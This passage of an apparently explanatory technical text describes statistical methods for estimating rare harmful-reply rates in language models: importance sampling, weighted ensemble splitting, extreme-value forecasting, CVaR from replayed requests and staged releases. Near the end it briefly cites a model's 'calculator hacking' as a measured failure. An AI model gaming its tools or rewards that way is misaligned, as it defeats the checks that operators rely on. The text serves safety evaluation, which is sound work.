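To study rarer failures, the operator can generate more of them. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, do this by drawing replies from a second model that is similar to the candidate but more prone to harm, then using importance weights to correct for the difference. For a request x and k sampled replies y₁ to yₖ, the estimated failure probability is

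(1/k) × Σ [p(yᵢ | x) / q(yᵢ | x)] × hᵢ

Here p is the candidate's probability of the reply, q is the second model's probability of it, and hᵢ is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise.

These are also weights for whole replies, which worked badly with a log, but now the operator chooses the model that writes the replies. The log came from the old assistant, which was not chosen to produce the candidate's failures, so the replies that matter most may have huge weights or be missing. A well-chosen second model writes those replies often, which makes their weights small.

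Suppose the candidate gives a harmful reply to some request once in 10,000 times, and the second model does so once in ten, with the same mix of harmful replies. Each harmful reply has weight 0.001. By the earlier formula for rare events, the test requires about 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 replies instead of 10,000. If 50 of 500 replies are harmful, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000, with a relative standard error of about 13%. Getting the same precision from the candidate's own replies would take more than half a million of them.

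The best possible second model would write only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the candidate does. Every weight would then equal the candidate's true failure probability, so a single reply would be enough to find it. Building this model would require already knowing that probability, and the models used in practice produce uneven weights.

The measured saving is therefore smaller, though still useful. Angell and colleagues tested five open-weight models on 313 harmful requests and matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate failure probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Their reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary replies per request, which contain only about one failure at that rate, so the comparison is less certain for the rarest failures.

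The same study shows why one reply per request is a weak test of any particular request. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them drew at least one harmful reply when the model was randomly sampled 10,000 times per request. Ordinary rewording also had a large effect. In one case, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%.

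The method needs access to the model's weights, and the researchers tested it only on single replies from models that don't reason before answering. It can also fail without warning. If the second model seldom writes the kind of harmful reply that the candidate writes, the sample will probably contain no such replies, and the estimate will be too low.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need a harmful model. It starts many replies with the candidate itself and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in harm, then copies replies in sparse groups and drops some from crowded ones. Each group's total weight stays the same, so the estimate is right on average for any grouping, but good grouping makes it more precise.

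A test of this method used a tiny story-writing model with a harm rate of about 1.24 in 100,000. Across 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, one version's estimates averaged 1.29 in 100,000, compared with 1.67 for the method of Angell and colleagues. But the standard deviation between runs was 2.0 in 100,000, larger than the harm rate, so an operator shouldn't rely on a single run.

This method's clearest advantage appeared when the researchers widened the definition of harm after sampling and reused the same samples. Under the widest definition, the average estimates from the method's main versions stayed within about 2% of the reference rate. Two methods that aim at a fixed definition gave average estimates about 60% too low, because they had seldom sampled the replies that the new definition added. An operator whose harm policy is likely to change may prefer this method even where it saves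 fewer samples.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies a related splitting technique to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, because text can't change in small steps.

All these methods help most when the operator already has requests that can trigger severe failures. To estimate a failure rate across all traffic, the operator can average the results over a random sample of requests, or sample risky groups more heavily and reweight, as with the training prompts earlier. If a candidate shared A's weakness in one language, drawing half of 100,000 replayed requests from that language would give about 1,000 severe failures, instead of 20 with a random sample. The other half should still cover the rest of the traffic, in case the operator is wrong about where the failures are.

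### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Even with better sampling, an operator can't test every request that will arrive after release. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a small test to forecast the riskiest ones in a larger deployment. For each request, they first estimate p, the probability that a reply shows the harmful behaviour. They then convert it to a score:

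ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that for many distributions the top scores follow a simple pattern. The logarithm of the share of requests above a score is roughly a straight line:

log P(score > ψ) = a × ψ + b

The slope a is negative. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that one request in n exceeds, and reversing the conversion gives its failure probability:

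ψₙ = −(log n + b) / a

pₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ))

The paper prints the first of these formulas with the wrong sign in front of b. The formulas imply that −log pₙ changes by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. Then −log pₙ falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Extending the line gives the forecasts below.

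| One request in | Has a failure probability above | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The last row is very sensitive to the riskiest requests in the test. If the second probability were 0.02% instead of 0.01%, the forecast for one request in a million would rise from 6.5% to about 14%.

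Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time. The researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful reply across up to 500,000 requests. The longest forecasts therefore extrapolated by about three orders of magnitude, much less than a forecast from thousands of requests to billions would require.

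In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute. A smaller test used repeated sampling to measure whether any useful harmful information appeared, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. Repeated sampling needs many replies per request, and the sampling method of Angell and colleagues can help with that. They used their estimates for 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, with good results.

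The method assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests and that the test is large enough to reach the range where the trend is linear. Attackers who adapt to the model break the first assumption, and so does a new tool that changes what users ask for. The forecast can be used to identify rare failures that will probably appear at scale, but it is weak evidence for ruling them out.

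### Calculating CVaR from a replay

Suppose the operator replays 200,000 logged requests with F, a new model, and the graders and reviewers find 9,000 minor failures and 20 severe ones. The worst 1% is 2,000 replies, made up of the 20 severe failures and 1,980 minor ones:

CVaR = (20 × 100 + 1,980 × 1) / 2,000 = 1.99

If the replies are weighted because the operator sampled some requests more heavily than others, the calculation includes replies in order from the highest loss down until their weights add up to 1% of the total.

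The operator can calculate an upper limit on CVaR from the count of severe failures. With 20 in 200,000 replies, the exact 95% upper limit on the severe failure rate is about 1.45 in 10,000. The earlier formula, 1 + 9,900 × the severe failure rate, then gives a CVaR of at most 2.44. A replay with no severe failures would need about 9,900 replies to show that CVaR is at most 4, because the 95% upper limit on the rate would then be about 3/9,900, which gives a CVaR of 4.

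These limits cover only the luck of the sample. The errors that OpenAI found in its replays can matter much more.

| Factor by which replay understates F's severe failures | F's true CVaR at the worst 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 1.99 |
| 1.5 | 2.49 |
| 2.5 | 3.48 |
| 5 | 5.95 |
| 21 | 21.8 |

F meets a CVaR limit of 4 only if replay understates its severe failures by no more than a factor of about three. Three of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low by at least that factor. Replaying more requests would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't correct the understatement, so the operator would do better to work on improving the test environment.

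Comparing two models' replayed failure rates is safer than relying on one model's rate, because their ratio is still correct if the replay environment misses the same share of failures for both. The operator should therefore replay the current assistant on the same requests as F, and be suspicious of the comparison if one model uses tools much more than the other.

### When to use a small staged release

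Replay doesn't cover harm that depends on users' reactions, such as whether they follow bad advice or come to depend on the assistant over several weeks. It also can't predict how traffic will change when a new model attracts different uses. In these cases, or when the replay environment has failed its check, the operator still needs to test the candidate with a small number of users.

A release of 10,000 replies is too small to certify a rare failure rate, but it can reveal a badly wrong forecast. For GPT-5.4, replay predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, or an average of 0.17 in a release of this size. The true rate would have produced about 3.5. A rule to stop the release after two cases would have caught the error about 87% of the time. If the forecast had been right, the same rule would have raised a false alarm about 1% of the time.

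The size of the first stage should depend on how much harm the operator is willing to risk. At F's upper limit of 1.45 severe failures in 10,000 replies, a stage of 10,000 replies would cause about 1.5 severe failures on average. If replay underestimated the rate by a factor of 21, the stage would cause about 30. Starting with 1,000 replies reduces that to about three. The operator can lower the risk further by withholding tools with irreversible effects, but the release then provides no evidence about those tools.

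If the results match the forecasts, the operator can add F to the configurations the system randomly chooses from, giving it a small, known probability of being chosen. New records will then include real outcomes for F, which the operator can reweight like those for A to E.
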